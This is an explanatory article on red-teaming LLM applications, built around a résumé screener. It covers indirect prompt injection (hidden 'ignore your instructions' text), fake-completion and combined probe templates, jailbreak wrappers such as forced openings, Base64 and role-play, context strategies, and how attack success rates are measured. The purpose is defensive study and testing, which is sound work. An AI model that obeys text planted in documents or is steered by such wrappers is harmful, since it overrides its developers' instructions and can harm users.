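# Prompt Templates and Context Strategies for Red-Teaming LLM Applications

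## Applications, context windows and red-teaming

A large language model continues text by repeatedly computing which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next and adding it to the end. An LLM application combines such a model with instructions, data and tools for a particular job, such as answering a bank's customers or summarising a lawyer's email. Red-teaming an application means sending it inputs designed to make it do things its developer did not intend, so that the developer can find weaknesses before someone else exploits them.

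Testers seldom write each of these inputs from scratch. Many use a prompt template, reusable wording with a slot for whatever they want the application to do. Others leave the request plain and change the text around it, such as the earlier conversation or a document the application will fetch. Both methods exploit the way an application feeds text to its model.

### One sequence of text

Suppose a company uses a model for the initial screening of applications for an engineering job. A developer writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives every time, telling it to compare a résumé with a list of requirements and answer yes or no. For each applicant, the program extracts the text from the uploaded file, adds it to the instructions and sends both to the model. If the model answers yes, a recruiter sees the résumé. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet et al., 2024) uses almost the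 same application to explain the problem, except that its screener gives a score from 1 to 10.

Real screeners can be more complicated. If the recruiter types a follow-up question, the program sends the earlier questions and answers along with it, because the model keeps no memory between calls. The program may also look up the company's hiring policy and paste in the relevant paragraphs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a general arrangement in which developers often put the system prompt first and the program fills in the rest from the conversation and outside sources. The developer instructions, conversation history, retrieved documents, tool results and user's message together make up the context. The context window is the limit on how much context a model can take in at once.

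The model receives the context as a single sequence of tokens. Chat interfaces insert special markers that label each part with a role, such as system, user or tool, but these markers are also tokens in that sequence.

This matters in a résumé screener because the people who contribute text want different things. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) points out that the person being assessed supplies the material for the assessment, so the developer has to trust the operator and distrust the candidate. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story, describes how Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, found a line at the bottom of a résumé telling ChatGPT to ignore its instructions and return a sentence praising the applicant. The line was in white text, and Taylor saw it only after turning the whole document black. *Measuring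 Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 196,682 real résumés that found hidden material meant to sway a screener in about 1%.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Older systems had the same kind of fault. Early payphones sent control signals down the same line as the caller's voice, and Chen and colleagues recall a phone hacker who made free calls by playing a 2600 Hz tone into the handset. In SQL injection, text that a visitor typed into a web form ran as a database command. Engineers fixed both problems by sending commands and data separately. A well-built website now passes the query and the customer's name to the database as separate arguments, so nothing in the name can become part of the query.

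In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the fix for SQL injection does not carry over to language models. Prompt injection is input that makes an application follow instructions other than its developer's or user's. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, whereas a model processes everything in its context the same way, to predict the next token. Training can make a model more likely to act on some passages than on others, but David C argues that this only adds a distinction the underlying technology does not make, so prompt injection may never get a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

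Chen and colleagues are more hopeful. They trained models to follow instructions only in the developer's part of a query and to ignore any in the data part. On a Llama model, this reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 97% to 9%. The success rate of another, which uses the model's gradients to search for effective strings, fell from 97% to 58%. These are large improvements, but the training doesn't guarantee that the model will keep instructions separate from data, as a database can.

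Even with better markers, whether a sentence is an instruction would still depend on the job. "Please reply by Friday" in a cover letter is information to a screener but a task to an assistant that handles the recruiter's correspondence. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) illustrates this with an email whose wording stays the same while its status changes with the messages around it. A developer therefore can't just delete every imperative sentence from incoming documents. David C warns that deleting known attack phrases is also of limited use, because an attacker can always rephrase.

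### Ranking messages by role

Model providers respond by training the model to rank its sources. Wallace and colleagues introduced this idea, the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. *IH-Challenge*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, uses a version that ranks system messages from the provider first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results. The résumé screener's standing instructions would sit at the developer level. If a high-ranking message contains a PIN and an order to keep it secret, the model should refuse when the user asks for it.

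Guo and colleagues write the rule as a calculation on sets of responses. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be all possible responses, and let $\mathcal{C}_i$ be the responses that the $i$-th role, counting from the top, would accept. Then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if the overlap contains anything,} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A lower-ranking instruction narrows the choice when it fits with what stands above it, and drops out when it doesn't.

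In the résumé screener, the developer's instruction allows two responses, "yes" and "no". If the résumé contains a request to print "teapot", the model ignores it under the hierarchy because it falls outside those responses. If the résumé contains a request to answer "yes", a model that applies the rule literally follows it, because "yes" is permitted, and the applicant decides the outcome. The hierarchy protects the company only if the developer's instruction is read more narrowly, as "give the answer that the requirements warrant". For an unqualified applicant, that reading permits only "no", so the request conflicts with it. But the model must then assess the résumé correctly before it can recognise the conflict.

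Developers can close some of this gap by hand. Barach's example of a well-assembled prompt puts the candidate's text between markers and includes a trusted instruction not to follow anything between them. This is sensible, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), such delimiters and warnings create no hard security boundary. The role assigned to the résumé text also matters. Under the mapping in *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a file that arrives as a structured tool result stays at the tool level, even if the interface carries it inside a user message. A developer who pastes the résumé in as ordinary user text gives it the same authority as the recruiter's own messages.

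Guo and colleagues built training tasks from a high-priority instruction, a short Python program that checks whether a response complies, and a blank space for a lower-priority message. During training, a second model filled the blank, tried its message on the model being trained, and revised it based on the result. The model being trained earned reward when its response passed the check. Some tasks penalised refusal, since a model could otherwise score well by refusing whenever a password came up. The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about 12 in 100 attempts still succeeded.

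In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation for why some prompt injections succeed. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activity, which marker surrounded a passage. Since only the markers differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. When they then labelled real user messages as tool output, the classifier still rated the text 76% to 88% likely to be the user's and at most 20% likely to be a tool's. The model seems to identify the speaker largely from how the text sounds, and less from the label. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent through a web page, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest.

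Those classifier tests covered four mid-sized models, and larger ones may behave differently. Ye and colleagues also think that current defences mostly memorise known attacks. Guo and colleagues report gains on attacks outside their training set, which is some evidence against this, but it is still unclear whether such training changes how a model represents roles or only adds more patterns to avoid.

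### Off-design behaviour

Off-design behaviour is anything an application does that its developer did not intend, whether or not it is harmful. The screener, for example, can do an unrelated task, such as printing "teapot" or writing a poem. It can also do its own task wrongly when instructed to, which is what the applicant with the white text wanted. Or it can reveal its system prompt, which contains the company's private list of requirements. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

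It can also take an action nobody asked for, if the developer has given it the means. For example, a screener that can send email might invite an unqualified applicant to interview. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term agent hijacking for cases where planted text causes such harmful actions. An agent here is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps.

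Off-design behaviour is a wider category than prompt injection. More than 90% of the hidden passages that Zhang and colleagues found contained no instructions, only lists of skills or invented experience in text too faint or too small to see. They call this data injection and count it as prompt injection. Under the narrower definition, which requires the application to follow somebody's instruction, it is closer to lying on a résumé. A screener that answers "yes" because of the hidden text has still gone wrong, and a test that checks only whether the application follows planted instructions would miss the most common trick in the sample.

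### Who attacks whom

In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. The recruiter, or anyone else with access to the screener's text box, types something that overrides the developer's instructions. Any harm falls on the developer, and sometimes there is none.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the application reads, without using the application directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when most people assumed that attacks would come from the user. They showed that hidden text on a web page could steer the Bing chatbot when it read the page from the browser's sidebar. A job applicant who hides instructions in white text on a résumé is doing the same thing to the recruiter. NIST notes that in many such cases the user is the victim.

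A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its provider's safety rules forbid. Chen and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, which set an untrusted user against the model's provider, from prompt injection, which involves a provider, a developer and an untrusted data source, and in which the attacker violates the developer's goals. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) separates attacks on hiring systems from jailbreaks because the attacker wants a favourable decision, not forbidden content. All three can count as failures of the instruction hierarchy when they lead a model to act against a higher-ranking instruction, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats them that way. The distinction still matters to testers because safety training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous topics would not be expected to catch a harmless-looking request to answer "yes".

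Prompt injection remains the main concern among security practitioners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it ranked first for the third year running in the August 2026 risk list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes such rankings for software developers.

### Testing an application

Red-teaming a bare model means sending it text and reading the output, usually to see whether it will produce something its provider forbids. Red-teaming an application also tests everything the developer has built around the model. Promptfoo's guide *LLM red teaming* lists faults that appear only in applications, including indirect injection, leaks of private data from the context and misuse of connected tools. It advises testing end to end, in conditions close to real use. Promptfoo has a testing tool to sell, but the advice is sound,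 as the résumé screener shows. White text can influence the model only if the program that reads the PDF extracts it. Barach notes that many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as employer and skills, and a planted command may be lost in the process. If the program that receives the model's answer accepts only "yes" or "no", it will discard "teapot".

A probe is one test input that a tester sends to an application. Its payload is the part that states what the tester wants, such as a harmless request to print "teapot". The tester might put the payload into a template that opens by presenting it as a routine formatting check and ends by asking for no other output. The same template can be reused with a different payload, such as a request to answer "yes". With a context strategy, the tester keeps the payload's wording but places it, for example, at the end of a long, ordinary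 résumé, under a heading that looks like the recruiter's own notes.

If the screener prints "teapot", text from an uploaded file has reached the model and the model has acted on it. This doesn't show whether an unqualified applicant could get a "yes" the same way, or whether anyone downstream would ever see the word. If the screener ignores the request, the model may have followed its instructions, but the PDF reader may also have dropped the text, or the template may have been an old one that the provider had already trained the model to resist. CAISI found that attacks written for a particular model did far better than known attacks the model had learned to resist.

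## How a probe is assembled

A tester who wants the résumé screener to print "teapot" has to decide what to write around the request and where to put it. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) expresses those decisions as a short formula and measures how much several of them matter. Its running example is also a résumé screener, which asks whether an applicant has at least three years of PyTorch experience.

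### The formula

Let $f$ be the model and $f(p)$ its response to a prompt $p$. The symbol $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text end to end. When nobody interferes, the application sends

$$p = s^t \oplus x^t$$

where $s^t$ is the developer's instruction and $x^t$ is the data it applies to. The superscript $t$ stands for the target task, the job the developer built the application to do. In the screener, $s^t$ is the question about PyTorch with an order to answer yes or no, and $x^t$ is the text that the program extracted from the applicant's PDF.

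The attacker has another task in mind, which Liu and colleagues call the injected task and mark with an $e$. It also has an instruction, $s^e$, and data, $x^e$. For the payload "print teapot", $s^e$ is "print" and $x^e$ is "teapot". The attacker replaces the original data with

$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is whatever procedure the attacker uses to combine the three. The application then sends $s^t \oplus \tilde{x}$ as usual. The injection succeeds if the response carries out the injected task instead of the target task, so here if the screener returns "teapot" and no verdict on the applicant.

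Splitting a payload into an instruction and data is more useful for longer tasks than for "print teapot". If $s^e$ is an instruction to correct grammar and $x^e$ is the sentence to correct, a tester can swap in a hundred sentences and compare each response with a known correct answer.

The formula also limits the attacker to changing the data. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the developer's instruction nor which model the application uses, and sends no trial queries. This is realistic for a job applicant, who can't test fifty versions of a résumé on a company's screener. The ban on trial queries rules out methods such as HouYi, a three-part probe from the same year that a tester builds by querying the application repeatedly.

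The formula has a single instruction followed by a single block of data, whereas many applications also include conversation history and tool results. It also doesn't cover hidden lists of skills in a resume, because a screener that believes them is still doing its target task.

### Five ways to build the data

Liu and colleagues compared five versions of $\mathcal{A}$. The simplest only appends the payload to the résumé, where it can look to the model much like any other request.

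A second version puts a separator $c$, such as a line break, before the payload. In ordinary writing a break often signals a new subject, so the model may treat what follows as a new task rather than more of the résumé. Another version adds $i$, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. This exploits the model's training to follow instructions, and the recruiter Louis Taylor found this kind of wording in white text.

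With fake completion, the attacker adds $r$, a false answer to the developer's question. The sequence then looks like a conversation in which the model has finished its task and someone is asking for the next one. An attacker who can guess the task can write a convincing answer, such as a short summary if the application summarises documents. Otherwise, the attacker has to use a general statement that the task is complete. The combined version uses all of these pieces and includes the separator twice to keep the false answer and the order to disregard earlier text separate.

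| Construction | Data the application receives | Score on GPT-4 | Score on PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | $x^t \oplus s^e \oplus x^e$ | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Separator | $x^t \oplus c \oplus s^e \oplus x^e$ | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Order to ignore the context | $x^t \oplus i \oplus s^e \oplus x^e$ | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Fake completion | $x^t \oplus r \oplus s^e \oplus x^e$ | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Combined | $x^t \oplus c \oplus r \oplus c \oplus i \oplus s^e \oplus x^e$ | 0.75 | 0.71 |

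To get these scores, Liu and colleagues took seven ordinary language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation, and used each one both as the target and as the injected task. That gave 49 combinations, and they ran 100 pairs of examples for each. The score measures how well the model did the injected task, so it is not an attack success rate. GPT-4 averaged about 0.76 on these tasks when given them directly, so 0.75 means that the combined probe worked almost every time it could have. The plain request scored 0.62, which means that in 2023 most of the effect came from simply putting a request in the data, and the wrapper added a smaller improvement.

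One reason is that Liu and colleagues tested older models, before Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy. They also sent GPT-4 the developer's instruction as a system message and the data as a user message, which gives text in a résumé the same authority as a message from the recruiter.

Across all ten models, the combined probe averaged 0.62, and larger models tended to be more vulnerable (correlation 0.63). Liu and colleagues suspect that larger models follow instructions better, including the attacker's. This is plausible, but ten models is a small sample, and OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size when it released the model.

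### What the defences did

Liu and colleagues also tried ten defences, five meant to stop the injected task and five meant to detect it, and none was good enough. Against the combined probe on GPT-4, the best prevention was having the model paraphrase the data first, which cut the average attack score from 0.75 to about 0.21. But paraphrasing also damaged the application's normal work. Its grammar correction score fell from 0.48 to 0.01, presumably because the paraphrase had rewritten the sentences that needed correcting. Wrapping the data in quotation marks only cut the attack score to about 0.48, and repeating the developer's instruction after the data did about as well.

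Detection results are more useful to a tester. One method checks whether the response is a valid answer to the developer's question, so it would catch "teapot" but miss an undeserved "yes". It missed every attack on summarisation and grammar correction, where almost any text could be a valid answer.

Another method, known-answer detection, gives the model the suspicious data along with an instruction to repeat a random string. If the model doesn't repeat the string, something in the data has probably overridden the instruction. This method missed only about 4% of combined probes and raised almost no false alarms, but it caught simpler probes much less often. With grammar correction as the target task and sentiment analysis as the injected task, it missed 53% of plain requests, 76% of probes that ordered the model to ignore the context and 86% of fake completions. Many of the probes it missed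 also changed the application's answer. A forceful probe is detected because it overrides the instruction to repeat the string, while a milder one can override the developer's instruction without affecting the string instruction. So a developer who tests a detector only with the strongest available template will probably overrate it.

These numbers are now mostly out of date. In agent experiments that Ye and colleagues published in 2026, a standard injection, a fake user command hidden in a web page, succeeded 0% to 2% of the time against newer OpenAI models. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, where it succeeded 26% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer models' improvement, because the hidden command asked the agent to upload a file of secrets, which is easier to recognise as an attack than a request to correct some grammar. Even so, the 2023 templates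 are unlikely to score 0.62 on a current model. Their main use today is as a minimum test that any defence ought to pass, as Liu and colleagues proposed.

### What practitioners say they do

People who attack models for fun or for a living work differently from researchers who write formulas, who need probes they can vary one piece at a time. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of these attackers about their methods. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions, asked each for further names, and invited interviewees to share their screens and demonstrate. The group included machine-learning engineers, academics, a game designer and a person who did inventory at a weed farm.

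Inie and colleagues sorted what they heard into 35 techniques, then grouped the techniques into 12 strategies and the strategies into five families, which differ in what the tester is trying to change.

Language strategies change the form of a request but not its content. The tester might write the request as code, encode it, change its formality, or insert symbols that programs use to mark the end of a text. A request to print "teapot" could become a line of code that outputs the word. Inie and colleagues count prompt injection, including orders to ignore earlier instructions, as a language strategy because it imitates the form of the developer's input.

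Rhetorical strategies manipulate the model much as a con artist manipulates a person. Testers distract it with an unrelated task, or get it to accept something small and then ask for slightly more with each message. Several interviewees described leading a model to treat its job as already done, the idea behind fake completion. In a gentler rhetorical strategy that Inie and colleagues call Socratic questioning, a tester refers to a social group indirectly, without slurs, to see whether the model supplies the stereotype on its own.

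With possible worlds, the tester describes a setting where the usual limits don't apply. One interviewee had the model act as an imaginary computer and, whenever a tool on it failed, declared that the fault no longer existed. In the harmless case, the tester asks the model to behave like a command line and then enters a command that prints "teapot".

Fictional strategies are less sweeping. They use a genre or character found in the model's training text, so the tester asks for a poem, a game or a forum post, or gives the model a part to play. Many real probes could be classed as either fictional or possible-worlds strategies.

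Stratagems exploit the way the system runs. Most of them retry a probe without changing it. A tester can generate the response again, open a new session to clear the history, or raise the temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random. Testers also ask the model to suggest better prompts, a practice that researchers have since automated.

The study is good evidence of what skilled people tried, but Inie and colleagues did not measure how often it worked. Their interviewees mainly attacked chatbots as users, and none of the 35 techniques deals specifically with text planted in a document for someone else's application to read. Interviewees also saw their methods stop working from week to week, and Inie and colleagues note that many techniques no longer worked on popular models by the time they published.

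One interviewee predicted that attacks exploiting real ambiguity about the appropriate response would outlast plain orders to ignore the instructions, and that looks right so far. A provider can train a model on every known form of such orders, but poems, roles and changes of subject also appear in thousands of legitimate requests.

### Why wrappers get past safety training

A jailbreak, unlike a request to print "teapot", has to overcome a trained refusal. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave two explanations of how a wrapper does this, and most later work starts from them.

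One way a wrapper can work is called competing objectives. Providers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and a wrapper can set these aims against each other. For instance, a tester asks the model to begin its answer with a particular cheerful phrase. Following that instruction seems harmless, but once the model has written the phrase, a refusal is a very unlikely continuation.

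The other explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns its general abilities from an enormous range of text and its refusals from a much narrower set of examples. If a tester encodes a request in Base64, which represents data as letters and digits, a capable model may be able to read it even though its safety training included nothing similar.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 requests drawn from the red-teaming work of OpenAI and Anthropic, and judged the responses by hand. GPT-4 answered 22% of the forbidden requests with the cheerful opening, 6% with a plain greeting in its place, and 3% with no wrapper. With a list of rules that banned common refusal phrases, it answered 25%, and with those rules reversed it answered none. The comparisons are well designed because they change only the part of the template that is supposed to matter. But the sample is small, and the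 difference between 22% and 6% is only five answers.

The Base64 result fits the other explanation. GPT-4 answered 34% of the encoded requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, and 91% of its responses were unclear, apparently because it couldn't decode the text. GPT-4's greater ability to read Base64 made it more vulnerable. Combining several wrappers got answers to 94% of requests from GPT-4 and 81% from Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

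Claude refused every role-play template in the test, even when the payload was a harmless control request. It seems to have reacted to the template rather than the payload, so a harmless payload can fail when the model recognises the template.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and they say their confirmation is only indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two explanations as a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for these failures were not sufficiently understood.

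Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct later test in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They read the internal activity of three open models at the last word of the user's request and again at the end of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn. At the first point, requests clustered by whether they were harmful, and at the second, by whether the model was going to refuse.

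To check that these were separate signals, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Pushing the model's activity in the "harmful" direction made it answer "Certainly" about innocent requests, while pushing it in the "refusal" direction generally left the answer at "No". So a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

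Some jailbreaks seemed to exploit this. Templates and machine-optimised suffixes generally lowered the refusal signal, and in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made the model register the request as harmless instead. The finding about templates fits the competing-objectives explanation fairly well, though it doesn't show that instruction-following lowered the refusal signal. All three models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

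Refusal also depends on formatting. When Zhao and colleagues removed the markers that close the user's turn, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal across five model families, but presents the separation's link to jailbreaks as a hypothesis.

There is also evidence from training that the objectives conflict. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), models kept a safety score above 97.5%, but over 30% of responses to safety prompts got the lowest mark for helpfulness. The paper did not test whether wrappers exploit this conflict.

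The evidence for mismatched generalization is weaker. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) reported that combining wrappers raised the success rate on gpt-oss-20b from 14.3% to 71.4%, and took this as support for mismatched generalization. They work for a security company and tested one open model with 70 prompts in seven categories. The two rates match one and five categories out of seven, so the measurement may be coarser than 70 prompts would allow. They also explain the effect as overload, in which the model has too much to attend to at once, but that is a different mechanism from safety training that never covered a type of input.

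Ye and colleagues offer a partly overlapping explanation, that models judge who is speaking by how text sounds. In one experiment, they added to each forbidden request a passage that argued for complying in the style of the model's own reasoning. About 61% of these attacks succeeded. When another model rewrote the passages to keep the argument but remove the style, success fell to 10%. Absurd reasons worked about as well as plausible ones. These results are hard to explain as persuasion, and they suggest that at least some wrappers work because the model gives them the authority of another part of the context.

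### Changing the context instead of the wording

A tester can keep the payload fixed and vary only where it seems to come from. Ye and colleagues built 212 templates around one command and placed them in web pages for an agent to summarise. They ranked the templates by how strongly the model's internal activity marked the command as the user's. About a quarter of the templates declared that the user had written the text, and these made up all of the top 5%.

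Position has a similar effect. Wei and colleagues sent a popular role-play template to GPT-4 as a user message, and it succeeded on none of the 32 requests. When they put it in the system prompt, it succeeded on 53%. They treated this as outside their main test because an ordinary user of an application can't edit the system prompt. A developer who red-teams an application with full control of its settings will find failures like this that no outsider could cause, and should record what access each probe needed.

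More access can make a result easier to interpret, however. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees wrote the system prompt himself and put a secret answer in it, so he could tell immediately whether a probe had extracted the secret or the model had made something up.

The table lists the main context strategies that these four groups used or described. There are separate experiments on long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

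| Context strategy | Part of the context it changes | Access the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Add a request to a document, with or without separators | Retrieved document or uploaded file | Control of one file or page; no queries |
| Put a false answer to the developer's task before the request | Document, made to resemble the model's earlier reply | Control of one file or page; a guess at the task helps |
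| Present the request as the user's own words | Tool result, such as a web page | Control of a page that the agent will read |
| Imitate the model's reasoning | User message or tool result | A text box or a page, and examples of how the model reasons |
| Imitate the developer's instructions | User message | A text box |
| Surround the request with a role, story or imagined setting | User message | A text box |
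| Invent earlier exchanges in which the model complied | User message, made to resemble conversation history | A text box |
| Ask for slightly more with each message | Conversation history | A session that keeps its history |
| Start again without the earlier messages | Conversation history, which the tester clears | Permission to open new sessions |
| Put the wording in the developer's instructions | System prompt | Developer access, or a copy of the application that the tester runs |

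## What a success rate measures

After choosing templates and context strategies, a tester sends the probes and reports the attack success rate, which is the share that worked. This rate depends on the application, but also on the payloads and templates in the test, the number of tries, the model's settings and the judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether a probe succeeded.

### One test, several rates

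Suppose a tester has four payloads for the résumé screener. They ask it to print "teapot", to answer "yes" for an unqualified applicant, to reveal the company's requirements, and to email the applicant an invitation to interview. The tester puts each payload into two templates, one that presents it as a routine formatting check and one that imitates the recruiter's notes, and sends every combination five times. These invented results show how many of the five tries worked:

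| Payload | Formatting check | Recruiter's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Print "teapot" | 4 | 2 |
| Answer "yes" | 0 | 3 |
| Reveal the requirements | 1 | 0 |
| Send an invitation | 0 | 0 |

The success rate is 25% if the tester counts probes, since ten of the 40 worked, and 75% if the tester counts payloads, since three of the four worked at least once. If the tester drops "teapot" because it harms nobody, these rates fall to 13% and 67%. If the tester has only the formatting template, the undeserved "yes", which would worry the company most, appears never to work.

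The success rate also depends on the model's settings. At temperature 0 the model gives almost the same answer every time, so each cell would probably become 0 or 5. The requirements, which leaked once in ten tries, would probably not leak at all, and the 75% would drop to 50%.

Suppose three of the six "teapot" answers were refusals that quoted the word. A judge that searches for "teapot" counts them as successes, but a person reading them would not, and the success rate would drop from 25% to 18%.

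Published rates are often of the second kind, the share of goals that the attacker reached at least once. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write this as

$$\text{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some try } t \le K\,\right]$$

where $q_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ goals, $y_{it}$ is the model's response on try $t$, $J$ is the judge and $K$ is the number of tries allowed. The bracket counts 1 if any try passes. With $K=1$, the formula gives the share of goals that a single try achieves.

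### Payloads and templates

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), researchers planted instructions in the documents behind six industrial tasks, such as procurement and customs classification. Over 3,000 trials, 65.1% of the attacks succeeded. The average varied only moderately by task, from 59.0% to 70.4%. Payloads that falsified the output succeeded 74% to 97% of the time, while those that tried to leak data succeeded 61% to 71%. A tester who tried only leaks on the screener might therefore underestimate the chance of an undeserved "yes".

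Some payloads don't test what their label suggests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Junjie Chu's team used to compare jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova's team judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, with seven borderline and two acceptable. Chu's team had concluded that models were especially easy to jailbreak on politics, but a high success rate on those requests may only show that most of them were acceptable.

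Templates have a similar effect. CAISI's new attacks succeeded 81% of the time against a model on which the best older attack succeeded 11% of the time. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured what a tester misses by reporting only one template. They used PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which one model writes a request, reads the target's answer and revises the request. Each of its three templates tells the attacking model to use a different approach: role-play, logical appeals or appeals to authority. They tested two small open models with 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

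| After three refinement rounds | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 53% | 61% |
| Logical appeal | 55% | 64% |
| Appeal to authority | 69% | 75% |
| At least one of the three | 88% | 93% |

Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates are complementary because each one works on some requests where the others fail. But three templates also mean three times as many tries, and the researchers did not run the best template three times for comparison. If each template's successes had fallen at random across the 100 requests, at least one template would have worked on about 93% of them for Mistral and 96% for Qwen. The measured figures are slightly lower, so the templates' successes overlap slightly more than chance would predict. Running the best template three times might have done as well.

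Either way, someone willing to try three templates can get 88 of the 100 requests answered, and a developer who sees only the 69% success rate won't know about 19 of them. The gap was also 19 points for a jailbreak that teaches the model a made-up code and then sends the request in it. On Mistral-7B, the best of 36 versions succeeded on 81% of requests, but each request was answered with at least one version. The average version succeeded on 16%.

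### Repeated tries

If each try has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

A 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries, without any improvement in the attack.

CAISI tested five injected tasks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one try and rose to 80% when CAISI attempted each attack 25 times.

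That is a large increase, but much smaller than the formula predicts if every task had a 57% chance of success on each try. The chance of failing 25 times in a row would then be $0.43^{25}$, less than one in a billion, and the success rate would be almost exactly 100%. The tasks must therefore have differed greatly in difficulty. Even a task with a one-in-nine chance per try would succeed at least once in 25 tries about 95% of the time, so most of the 20-point shortfall from 100% must come from tasks with much lower chances.

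For example, tasks with success rates of 100%, 95%, 83%, 6% and 1% on one try would average 57%, and about 80% over 25 tries. These figures are not CAISI's, and some of the variation may lie within tasks, since a command can be easier to plant in one situation than in another. CAISI does report that some tasks succeeded far more often than average and others far less. It also points out that a rare success can matter more than a common one, because stealing a user's files does more damage than sending a harmless email.

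The relevant figure depends on the attacker. A job applicant usually submits one résumé and never sees the verdict, so the one-try rate is the better guide. Someone who plants text on a page that an agent visits every day gets many tries without further effort.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn unequal difficulty into a way of predicting rates at large numbers of tries. They assume that the chance of success varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large $N$, the share of requests still unanswered after $N$ tries then shrinks roughly as

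$$1 - \text{ASR}@N \approx C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the shape of that curve. This is much slower than the exponential decline for a uniform chance, because the easy requests succeed early and leave the hard ones behind.

From 100 tries per request, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed share of successes into the formula for independent tries, was off by 12 points, partly because it assumes that a request with no successes in its first 100 tries will never succeed. The fitted curve applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so a tester has to fit it again after changing any of them.

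Repeated tries also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that in one of its own experiments, a fixed template and a target at temperature 0 made a hundred tries almost identical. It recommends counting the distinct responses, which is easy and would catch the problem immediately.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of success rates don't support the conclusions that researchers draw from them. They use the analogy of a drug trial in which more patients survive on a new drug than on the old one, but survival is measured after two years for the new drug and after three for the old. That result wouldn't show that the new drug is better.

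A success rate, they argue, is an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as access and number of tries. Two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions:

- Conceptual coherence: it must make sense to compare the two underlying probabilities for the claim in question.
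- Measurement validity: each rate must be a valid measurement of its own probability, which requires suitable payloads and an accurate judge.

Ordinary statistical tests don't check either condition, since a large sample can only make a mismatched comparison more precise.

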